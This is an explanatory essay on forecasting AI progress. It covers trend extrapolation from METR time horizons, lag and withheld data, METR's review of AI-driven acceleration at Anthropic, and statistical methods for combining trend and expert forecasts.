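The best-known long-range projection of AI is Ajeya Cotra's from 2020, which used a method that became known as biological anchors. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system as capable as a person, using a weighted average of five guesses such as the computing capacity of the human brain. She then projected how fast companies' supply of computation would grow and how much more they could do with it as algorithms improved. Her forecast was the year in which supply would meet need,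 and it centred on the 2050s.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with foreseeing the enormous growth in data centres. It attributes most of the error in her forecast to algorithmic progress. She assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but later data from Epoch AI put the gain at about 200%, or a tripling each year. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 1.3⁵ ≈ 3.7 and the second by 3⁵ = 243, a 65-fold difference.

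Cotra's mistake came from thin data and an adjustment in the wrong direction. Her main source covered six image-recognition models, for which the computation needed to reach a fixed score had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68% a year. She reduced that rate because she expected progress on a general system to be slower than on a simple benchmark that researchers could work on directly. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks. Cotra had written that she had spent less time on this input than on any of the other three in her formula, and that readers might want to change it.

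Only these inputs have been tested. Nobody yet knows whether general AI will arrive in 2030 or 2055, so the common view that her date was 20 years too late is also a forecast.

### Which window and which curve

Forecasters who extend a trend have to choose where it begins. In METR's January 2026 data, the 50% horizon doubles every 89 days for models since 2024 and about every 196 days for the full series since 2019. The table extends each trend for a year from Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon METR put at 5 hours 20 minutes.

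| Data used | Doubling time | Projected horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | about 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

The choice of window changes the forecast almost fivefold. In November 2026, a year after Opus 4.5 came out, the best models could reportedly finish tasks of about one work week. If the report refers to 50% success, that is closest to the middle row, which starts in 2023. But this is weak evidence that 2023 was the right starting year, because METR had added longer tasks in the meantime and its interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under 3 hours to over 12. Starting from the two ends of that interval, the slowest trend alone gives forecasts from 10 to 44 hours.

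A trend fitted to a short window of data reflects a change of pace sooner, but its slope is noisier. If models come out at a steady rate and their scores scatter equally around the trend line, the error in the slope is proportional to 1 / W^1.5, where W is the length of the window. Halving the window makes the error 2.8 times as large. Forecasters in early 2025 faced this problem because they had only about a year of data on the faster progress.

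Todd writes that it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue, so he often forecast about halfway between that pace and the earlier, slower one. Progress continued at the faster pace, and he blames these halfway forecasts for much of his error.

Todd's choice of the midpoint was more defensible than he makes it sound. With METR's two doubling times, a year's growth is either 3.6-fold or 17-fold, and the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 8-fold. A forecaster who picks the midpoint will be wrong by a factor of 2.2 whichever trend holds, while one who picks the wrong trend will be wrong by a factor of 4.7. The midpoint is a sensible single number for a forecaster who can't tell which trend will hold, but it is a poor description of what she expects, which is growth either much slower or much faster. Staying at the midpoint as evidence for the faster trend came in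 would have been a mistake, but Todd says he had moved by the end of 2025.

He also says he was wrong to treat every percentage point gained on a benchmark as the same amount of progress. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects only another two points after 4% will be far too low. Near the top of the scale, a straight-line forecast is too high instead, because in odds, going from 90% to about 95% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

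Time horizons have no upper limit, so the choice of curve is more open. The usual assumption is exponential growth, in which each doubling takes equally long. A paper in February 2026 proposed an alternative. The familiar one is an S-curve, which rises to a ceiling L. At height y, its growth rate is

k(1 − y / L),

where k is the rate at the beginning. When y is a tenth of the ceiling, growth has slowed by only 10%, which nobody could detect in data as noisy as METR's. At half the ceiling it has slowed by 50%. Data from the early part of an S-curve therefore look exponential and contain almost no information about where the ceiling is.

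Growth could also be faster than exponential. Suppose the first doubling of the time horizon takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time. After a year the horizon would be about 10.5 times as long, compared with 8 times under steady doubling, a difference well within METR's usual margin of error. After 40 months, steady doubling gives a factor of about 1,000, while on the accelerating curve the doubling time reaches zero and the projected horizon becomes infinite. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, count disagreement over this kind of acceleration among the main weaknesses of forecasting from time horizons, because it leads to vastly different predictions. Forecasters cannot yet tell from the data which curve is right, so they have to choose one by judgement and should say so. The choice of curve affects a forecast for next year much less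 than the choice of window does, but it matters more than anything else in the calculation for 2030.

### How many tests is this?

Many forecasts were wrong, but most were wrong for the same reason. AI models improved faster from 2024 onwards than they had before, which raised scores in mathematics, programming and virology at the same time.

How strongly the 2022 tournament favours the experts over the superforecasters depends on whether its four AI results were independent. Dividing the experts' probability for each result by the superforecasters' gives ratios of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 in the experts' favour. If the results were independent, the ratios can be multiplied, and someone who started at even odds should end at about 65 to 1 that the experts had the better model of AI progress. If the results amount to a single test measured four times, the odds are only the typical ratio of 2.8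 to 1. The right figure is somewhere in between, probably nearer the lower one, because three of the four results were tests of language models that improved together.

Forecasters who habitually make bold predictions also look accurate when progress is fast. *AI 2027* would have predicted rapid progress in 2025 whether or not it was about to happen, and its scenario came closer than most because rapid progress did happen. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, have since moved their dates earlier again after METR's November report. Questions on which bold forecasters were wrong are the best way to tell insight from a habit of boldness. Bold forecasters were wrong about the laboratory trial with novices, public concern about technology, OpenAI's valuation and, in the case of the climate specialists, the hydrogen price, but there are too few such questions for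 a reliable ranking.

Forecasters who expect fast progress have an easier time on benchmark questions than they would on a random sample of things AI might do. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that current models fail and future ones might solve, since a test on which scores stayed at zero for a decade would be of little use. Question writers also have their own interests, and about half of the AI Digest survey concerned benchmarks related to automating AI research, the central idea of *AI 2027*. On employment, by contrast, Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect by now, and there has been none.

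The case for AI experts is therefore narrower than Todd's ranking suggests. In 2022 they predicted how quickly language models would improve better than superforecasters did, though still poorly. By 2026 superforecasters had caught up or gone slightly ahead on time horizons, perhaps because the evidence was public by then and they revise their views readily. Virology specialists had no advantage in predicting the results of either the virology test or the laboratory trial. Paying attention to the recent pace of AI seems to have helped most, which machine learning specialists are likely to do and others can learn to do.

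Accuracy on short-range questions has not yet shown who is right about the longer term. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on existential risk. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better on the 2025 questions than people who expected them later. The next tournament questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that general AI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he has, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99 / 0.91) if he hasn't.

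## What can be inferred when the newest evidence is late or withheld?

A trend line starts from its last data point, and in AI that point is usually months old when a forecaster sees it. If a capability doubles every d months and the evidence is L months old, the present level is

2^(L/d)

times the measured one. With a doubling time of four months, four-month-old evidence hides a factor of two. The correction is uncertain too, because forecasters don't know d exactly. METR's doubling times run from 89 to 196 days, depending on the starting year, so a lag of 120 days hides a factor of between 1.5 and 2.5.

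METR's margins of error are often wider than the error caused by lag. Averaging several tests reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for lag, which makes current systems look weaker than they are whenever capability is growing. For example, averaging ten tests from July gives a better estimate of capability in July but doesn't show how much it has grown since.

Delays also add up. A company may use a new model internally for months before releasing it. Testers then need time to run it and check the results, and publication takes longer if the company has to approve the text. If internal use lasts three months, testing and publication take one month each, and capability doubles every four months, the published figure is too low by a factor of 2^(5/4) ≈ 2.4.

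The wait for a release can be long. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026 and had released none of them by early November. Their lead depends on the measure. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Model 2 led by only 1.5 points on the company's capability index, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. The blogger guesses that Anthropic built it for internal work and neglected general skills.

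Forecasters can predict the best published score next spring by extending the trend in published scores, without correcting for lag, because similar delays will apply then. To estimate what AI companies have today, they also have to account for progress in the months that published results don't yet cover.

A steady publication delay doesn't affect the measured rate of growth, but a changing one does. If the delay grows from two months to six during a year, that year's publications cover only eight months of progress, and growth looks a third slower than it is. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, argues that AI's recent acceleration is visible only to people who count unreleased models. But they have to date every model the same way. If they date old models by release and new ones by the end of training, they remove the delay from only the new ones and measure an acceleration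 that didn't happen.

### What the public record contains

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones from public data but audited the data instead. His sample has 62 AI systems released up to 12 August 2026, of which 35 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained model, and 27 are closed. He wanted to relate the computing power used to train each system to its METR time horizon, but only seven systems had both figures.

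| | Closed systems (27) | Open-weight systems (35) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of training compute | 8 | 35 |
| METR time horizon | 26 | 0 |
| Both | 7 | 0 |

None of the closed systems from 2026 in the sample has a compute estimate, so outsiders can't use these data to tell whether the newest models improved because of more training compute or better methods.

The measurements also come from very few sources. METR's time horizons supply 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, or 73%. Costa calculates that the results are about as diverse as if they came equally from 1.85 sources. These figures somewhat overstate the concentration, because the 52 results appear to be two horizons for each of 26 models, at 50% and 80% success, and METR reads both off the same curve. Counting each model once would reduce METR's share to 26 of 45, or 58%. Any mistake in METR's tasks would still affect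 most of the evidence.

Costa also compared METR's old and new scales, using seven models that METR had measured on both. The line relating the logarithms of the old and new time horizons had a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. A model with twice another's horizon on the old scale would therefore have about 2.3 times its horizon on the new one (2^1.206, with a range of 2.0 to 2.6). A forecaster who combined old and new scores in one series could mistake this stretching for faster progress. Seven models are too few to measure the stretching well, and Costa estimates that reliably detecting a stretch of 10% would take about 31.

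The audit is a preprint by a single author, who calls his data "an audit sample, not a census". He chose systems partly because they had the records he needed, so his percentages don't describe AI systems in general. His selection probably strengthens the evidence that complete records are scarce, since he was looking for systems with useful data and still found only seven with complete records.

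### Data withheld by choice

If a clerk accidentally loses a fifth of a hospital's files, the rest still give a fair picture of the patients, and statisticians can treat the lost files as missing at random. They can't do this when someone chose which files to remove, because the reason for removing a file may be related to its contents. Costa points out that whether a model's training compute is public depends on who developed the model, when they developed it, and whether it is open.

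Suppose four companies' models gained 4, 6, 10 and 14 points on an index over a year. If the two fastest companies keep their figures secret to protect their methods, the published average is 5, while the true average is 8.5. If the two slowest keep theirs secret to avoid worrying investors, the published average is 12. More data from the companies that published wouldn't correct either error, so the forecaster has to judge why the others withheld theirs.

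Withheld figures can also be evidence. If a company would withhold its figures 80% of the time when progress is fast and 40% of the time when it is slow, their absence doubles the odds that progress is fast. The odds don't change if the company would withhold the figures regardless of how fast progress is.

Forecasters sometimes turn to figures that arrive sooner, such as revenue. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This pattern could reflect Anthropic's rising share of the total rather than faster growth at individual companies, since Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. If Anthropic starts with a tenth of the two companies' combined revenue and grows 10-fold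 a year while OpenAI grows 3.5-fold, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate changes.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR tried to fill some of these gaps by investigating at Anthropic, using the company's private data, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It published a report on 5 November. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI itself, and what might slow it down.

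According to the passages thezvi quotes, METR saw scores for unreleased models, years of data on computing power and efficiency, staff numbers, staff surveys, code output and spending on AI agents. It held about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded especially sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers often met METR's staff, collected data for them and gave feedback. Anthropic refused a few requests for data.

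The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to a reference page by hugobowne, this version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The two datasets overlap too little for Anthropic's scores to be compared directly with Epoch AI's. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) is based on Anthropic's index. Scripps News quoted METR as writing that Anthropic had apparently made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

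Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. This range is expert judgement, although thezvi calls it a confidence interval. It extends lower than the interval from the index, presumably because METR also allowed for faults in the index.

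One such fault is that the index mostly measures tasks whose results are easy to check. In its article on whether AI capabilities have accelerated, Epoch AI had similarly warned that the acceleration it found in 2024 may have been smaller on tasks whose results are harder to verify. The baseline may also be too low. METR thinks Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. If the normal rate was 25% higher than the measured one, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5.

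METR may also have underestimated the acceleration. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text on uncutnews.ch, which isn't a reliable source in its own right, lists signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. It adds that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

### How much of it came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae reports that METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from the use of AI. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would still be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before without using AI. METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

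The 80% is less certain than the doubling, because METR could measure how quickly scores rose, but nobody could observe how quickly they would have risen without AI. The developers in METR's 2025 trial faced the same problem and misjudged even whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. METR had more evidence than those developers, since it could compare several inputs over years. Its staff were also told that people still do the research, with AI's help, and that AI can't yet make the most important contributions on its own.

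In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees with access to the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double what staff had estimated for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

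Redwood Research's rough formula for converting individual uplift into AI progress allows a comparison between the polls and the index. A true twelvefold uplift would make progress about 2.9 times as fast, near the top of METR's range. If AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast, as METR's two central estimates imply, the formula gives an uplift of about 4.2 times, and the employees' answers would be nearly three times too high. The calculation is too rough to refute the polls, but it shows that METR could find a doubling without accepting the employees' answers.

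METR also saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. Its understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed information came in, and it said it was not confident in its final view. Forecasters should take that warning seriously, since a view that changed several times in 11 weeks could easily have changed again with another week.

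### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including much of the bottleneck analysis. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material. METR wrote that the public "has to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal".

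The full report might not have settled the matter either. According to the German translation, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. METR's team disagreed about the conclusions, and the doubling is the view of most of the people who worked on the project.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he said publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised Anthropic would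 publish its own analysis within weeks.

His argument is reasonable for details of training methods. It is weaker for totals, such as the share of progress that METR attributes to each cause, because a competitor could hardly copy them. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material falls into each category. Naam called the redactions irresponsible for a company that says it may soon double its pace of progress, and contrasted them with OpenAI's publication of its agents' success rates. thezvi preferred a redacted report to none, but suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

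### Who changed their minds

Some forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, moved their dates for advanced AI earlier. Ajeya Cotra concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's safety policy that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra works at METR, so her agreement isn't independent confirmation.

thezvi made only minor changes because he had already expected a result like this. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times. In his view, anyone who had to revise their forecast a lot had made a mistake earlier. That is too harsh on people who had good reasons to expect less. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Redwood's formula gives about 1.2 for the 1.55-fold uplift that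 the organisation had estimated in April, so his expectation followed from what he believed about individual researchers.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offered another explanation. In Naam's summary, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and how much came from AI remains open. This need not contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute, because Anthropic could also have spent more on staff, data or experiments. Part of the dispute may be about definitions. If the economists count the cost of running AI agents as an input, the same agents could count as spending in their analysis and as AI's contribution in METR's.

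Naam adds that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public results came from Anthropic catching up with the leaders. A trailing company can use methods others have already shown to work, so its fast growth may not last once it leads. He also distrusts forecasts based on capability indexes, because he found a gap between benchmarks and the companies' own research tasks. His objection to the index is strong against anyone who treats METR's result as a doubling of all AI progress, but METR limited its claim to one company and to well-specified tasks.

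### When the assessor's evidence is hidden

A reader who can't see the evidence has to decide how much weight to give the conclusion alone. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that AI has substantially accelerated Anthropic's progress. She also thinks METR would report this 80% of the time if it were true and 20% if it weren't. A report from METR then multiplies her odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, which raises the chance to 63%. If she thinks METR would report it half the time even if it weren't true, the factor is only 1.6 and the chance rises to 41%. What she knows about an assessor matters because it changes her estimate of one of these two rates.

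An assessor's record is one guide to how far to trust its judgement. METR has published evaluations of AI models since 2023 and has openly corrected its own errors, but it has hardly any record on how fast a company is accelerating, since nobody has been able to score its judgements about that. Skill at testing models may not carry over. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. This counts in its favour, because a conclusion that goes against an assessor's expectations is less likely to come from wishful reading of ambiguous evidence.

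METR has also shown that it will publish results a company doesn't want. METR (2026) wrote in its review that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. During the autumn investigation, METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (Scripps News).

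METR is funded by donations and, according to METR's *Featured Research*, does not accept payment for its risk assessments, but AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. It needs their goodwill to be invited back. Its staff could also be quicker than a sceptical economist to see an acceleration, because METR exists to investigate dangerous AI capabilities. Anthropic could have reasons to make progress look either fast or slow. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and fast progress may attract investors as much as it worries regulators.

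METR's access to Anthropic's internal data made some errors less likely. In a July note on Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output, METR (2026) had listed doubts that such data could partly resolve, such as whether AI wrote longer code. In the autumn, METR could look at code output across the company and for some research teams. But METR described its pipeline of information as "relatively narrow", and its estimate depended on Anthropic's staff and Anthropic's index. METR's estimate of 1.9 is therefore not independent of the company's own estimate of 1.7. A flaw in the index would affect both, so a reader who has already taken the company's estimate into account should update only a little on METR's.

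Publication rules matter most when a company can choose among several reports. Suppose it invites three assessors, each with the 80% and 20% rates above, and releases a single report, one that finds an acceleration. The chance that at least one assessor finds an acceleration is 99% if it is real and 49% if it isn't. The published report therefore multiplies the reader's odds by only 2, even though the assessor who wrote it was honest. Readers can guard against this by asking whether the company announced the assessment beforehand and whether the assessor could have published the opposite conclusion.

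METR could publish its conclusions about Anthropic without the company's approval, but that freedom isn't standard. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that both choose who reviews them. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies covered in an earlier METR report decided which private evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. In October, under an arrangement separate from the November report, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, and they can publicly dispute its redactions. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need permission to publish.

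How far a reader should move also depends on where she started. If she expected Anthropic's progress to speed up by a factor of 1.2 and gives METR's estimate of 2 equal weight, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is √(1.2 × 2) ≈ 1.5. If she expected 1.5, she would end at about 1.7. Equal weight may be too much for METR's less certain findings. The doubling deserves the most trust because it has a published interval and is supported by some public scores. The 80% attributed to AI deserves less. The finding of no bottlenecks deserves the least, because METR itself doubted it and readers can't examine the analysis.

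Some of the withheld evidence will become available later. If Anthropic releases Models 3 and 4, outside testers can score them on public benchmarks and compare the results with the company's trend before October 2025, using the date each model finished training. Scores close to that trend would be strong evidence against a doubling. If the scores are well above it, they would support METR's view of the pace of progress, but they wouldn't show how much of the increase came from AI.

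## How can judgement and data be combined in one forecast?

A forecaster with a trend line and a panel of experts can average their forecasts, but she has to decide how much weight to give each. In 1969 John Bates and Clive Granger published a formula for the best weight. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, credits them and a researcher named Reid with the first general method for combining forecasts optimally.

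### The best weight for two sources

Bates and Granger assumed that each source is right on average, so that its errors are as often too high as too low. Let s₁ and s₂ be the typical errors (standard deviations) of the trend and the panel, and let r be the correlation between their errors. If the trend gets weight w and the panel gets 1 − w, the average squared error of the combined forecast is

V = w²s₁² + (1 − w)²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)r·s₁·s₂.

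Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. At its lowest point the slope is zero:

2w·s₁² − 2(1 − w)s₂² + 2(1 − 2w)r·s₁·s₂ = 0.

Solving for w gives the trend's best weight:

w₁ = (s₂² − r·s₁·s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂).

In an example with invented numbers, a trend predicts that a time horizon will double 3 times in a year, with a typical error of 0.8 doublings. A panel predicts 1.5 doublings, with a typical error of 1.2, and the correlation r between the two errors is 0.3. The trend's weight is then 1.152 / 1.504 ≈ 0.77, and the combined forecast is about 2.65 doublings, or 6.3-fold growth.

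The combined forecast has a typical error of 0.75 doublings, only slightly better than the trend's 0.8. The exact weight hardly matters, since any weight on the trend between 0.6 and 0.9 keeps the typical error below 0.78.

### Correcting a known bias

The formula gives poor results if one source is usually wrong in the same direction. Suppose the panel's past forecasts have been one doubling too low. The forecaster should first raise the panel's current forecast from 1.5 to 2.5 doublings, which makes the combined forecast about 2.9 doublings. Without the correction, the combined forecast would include 23% of the panel's bias.

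She rarely knows the bias that well. Suppose the panel's last four forecasts missed by an average of one doubling, and its errors have a standard deviation of 1.2 doublings. Even if the four misses were independent, her estimate of the bias would have a standard error of 1.2 / √4 = 0.6. If, before seeing the misses, she expected any bias to be around 0.6 doublings in either direction, she should correct for only half of the average miss. Groups' past underestimates of AI mostly shared one cause, which is another reason to correct only partially.

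Recent errors can also help predict the next error. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) adjusts combined forecasts for this pattern and reports that the adjustment makes "optimal" weights competitive where they had done poorly on new data.

### When a weight turns negative

If r is 0.8 instead of 0.3, the trend's weight rises to 1.24 and the panel's falls to −0.24. The combined forecast is then 3.35 doublings, which is higher than either individual forecast.

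A negative weight on the panel can make sense. When errors are highly correlated, the panel and the trend usually miss in the same direction, and the panel usually misses by more. If the panel's forecast is far below the trend, both are therefore probably too low, and the best estimate is above the trend. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, show that the less accurate source's weight turns negative when the correlation between the errors, r, exceeds the smaller typical error divided by the larger one, here 0.8 / 1.2 ≈ 0.67.

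But r is hard to estimate. With ten past pairs of forecasts and a measured correlation of 0.8, a 95% interval for the true correlation runs from about 0.34 to 0.95. Even if the forecaster knew both typical errors exactly, the combined forecast could range from 2.7 to 4.6 doublings across that interval, or from 6-fold to 24-fold growth. Winkler and Clemen (1992), in *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, identify this instability as an important reason estimated weights tend to perform poorly in practice.

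When combining forecasts, forecasters usually replace negative weights with zero. Radchenko and colleagues found that a different cut-off often works better. On the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, their method beat equal weights by more than 10% for inflation and more than 20% for unemployment. Tuning such a cut-off takes a long record of forecasts of the same quantity, which forecasters of AI capabilities don't have.

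### The record of equal weights

Weights chosen to be optimal often do worse in practice than equal weights, although in theory they can't. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, reviewed over 50 years of research and found simple averages hard to beat. In a 1982 competition with 1,001 data series, the simple average outperformed the individual forecasting methods. In a later competition with 100,000 series, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly data, and the median of four simple methods came sixth.

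The usual explanation of this "forecast combination puzzle" is that estimating the weights introduces more error than the better weights remove. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that two sets of weights must differ by a surprising amount before their results differ meaningfully.

Complicated weights can still beat simple ones when there is enough data. The method that came second in the later competition set its weights using 42 features of each series. It could use that many because it learned from the whole collection of series.

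Equal weights are also a poor choice when one source is clearly better. Clemen and Winkler (1986) point out that using equal weights means treating the forecasts as interchangeable. In the invented example, equal weights would give a typical error of 0.81 doublings, slightly worse than using the trend alone.

A compromise is to weight each source by 1/s² and ignore the correlation. Bates and Granger suggested this too, and Wang and colleagues report that it did better in later tests than weights that tried to account for correlation. In the example, the trend's weight would be 1.44 / (0.64 + 1.44) ≈ 0.69, and the typical error would still be about 0.75. But if the forecaster also ignored the correlation when stating her uncertainty, she would claim a typical error of 0.67 and be overconfident.

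### How much is agreement worth?

Correlated errors also limit what a forecaster gains by asking more people. If n experts have the same typical error s, and every pair's errors have correlation r, the average squared error of their mean forecast is

s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

Their average is therefore as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent experts. Ten experts whose errors correlate at 0.6 are worth 10 / 6.4 ≈ 1.6 independent ones. If each is typically off by 1.5 doublings, their average is off by 1.2, which is the panel's error in the earlier example. A thousand such experts would only reduce it to 1.16.

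If experts' errors have a correlation of r, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/r independent experts, or 1.67 when r is 0.6. Two experts whose errors correlate at 0.2 are also equivalent to 1.67. Adding one person who relies on different evidence can therefore be as useful as adding hundreds who read the same charts. Wang and colleagues likewise recommend combining different types of methods and sources of information, because forecasters usually work from overlapping information and make similar errors.

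A forecaster should average the forecasts of similar experts before combining them with other sources. If she averaged ten panellists' forecasts and a trend line with equal weights, the trend would get only 9% of the weight, even though the panel provides less information than two independent people would.

### Weighting experts by test questions

A forecaster can test experts rather than treat them equally. Roger Cooke's Classical Model is one procedure for doing this. Experts answer the questions of real interest along with test questions from their field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, they typically give a median and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

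Cooke's method scores the answers in two ways. Statistical accuracy measures whether the true values fall where the expert said they would. For a perfectly calibrated expert, 5% should fall below the range, 45% between its lower end and the median, 45% between the median and its upper end, and 5% above it. With N test questions, the test statistic is

2N · Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

where sᵢ is the share of true values that fell in each band and pᵢ is the expected share. The accuracy score is the p-value, roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight.

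Suppose two experts, Ana and Ben, answer ten test questions. The true values fall in Ana's four bands 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, and in Ben's 3, 2, 2 and 3 times. Ana's accuracy score is 0.83 and Ben's is 0.0018, because six of the ten true values fell outside his ranges. Even if his narrower ranges gave him three times her information score, her weight would be about 150 times his. Ten questions can be enough for this method to remove almost all of an overconfident expert's weight.

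Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies with 4 to 21 experts each. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 32 of them, but the comparison used the same questions that had set the weights. Robert Clemen, who had raised this objection earlier, left out one test question at a time and predicted it using weights set on the rest. Cooke's weights then won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance.

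Colson and Cooke, who were testing Cooke's own method, therefore set the weights with 80% of the test questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on the product of statistical accuracy and information, which is higher when ranges are narrower. They had twice the information of equal weights but only about 75% of the statistical accuracy, so a forecaster who mainly wants to avoid surprises could reasonably prefer equal weights.

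By 2019 the collection had grown to 49 studies with 516 experts, according to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019). Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method fairly demanding. For AI, the test questions could be about benchmark results that testers have obtained but not yet published. These questions would probably identify overconfident experts, but they might not show who is best at longer forecasts.

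Colson and Cooke also warn about averaging experts' ranges. Suppose one expert expects 1 to 2 doublings and another expects 4 to 5. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 2.5 to 3.5, which both experts consider unlikely. Averaging the probabilities they give to each outcome keeps both possibilities. In 18 of the 33 studies, a statistical test rejected the averaged ranges as inaccurate at the 5% level.

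### Pushing probabilities away from 50%

Averaged probabilities can also be too cautious. Suppose five people start at even odds, and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that favours an event by 3 to 1. Each of them forecasts 75%, so their average is also 75%. But someone who had all five pieces would put the odds at 3⁵ = 243 to 1, or 99.6%.

Extremising corrects for this by moving the average further from 50%. A common method raises the odds to a power a:

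p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

With a = 2, extremising changes an average of 75% to 90%. The Good Judgment Project used this method. Tetlock and Gardner report in *Superforecasting* that it helped ordinary forecasters more than teams of superforecasters, who had already shared much of their information.

Making a combined forecast more extreme backfires if the forecasters all relied on the same evidence. If five people each said 75% after reading the same report, the combined forecast should stay at 75%. Moving it to 90% improves the Brier score by 0.0525 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.2475 if it doesn't, so the move improves the expected score only if such events happen more than 82.5% of the time.

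Extremising also makes shared mistakes worse. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave an average probability of 9.7% to four AI results that all occurred, and extremising with a power of 2 would have lowered this to 1.1%. AI forecasters should extremise only if the group's record shows that its probabilities have been too cautious.

### Reports that are sometimes false

A leaked test result or a company's announcement usually isn't a forecast that can go into an average. It is evidence for or against a claim, and the forecaster can use it to change the odds. Suppose a genuine report would appear 90% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the report is genuine. Otherwise it is worthless, and its content is as random as a coin toss. The chance of seeing the report is then

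0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 if the claim is true, and

0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26 if it is false.

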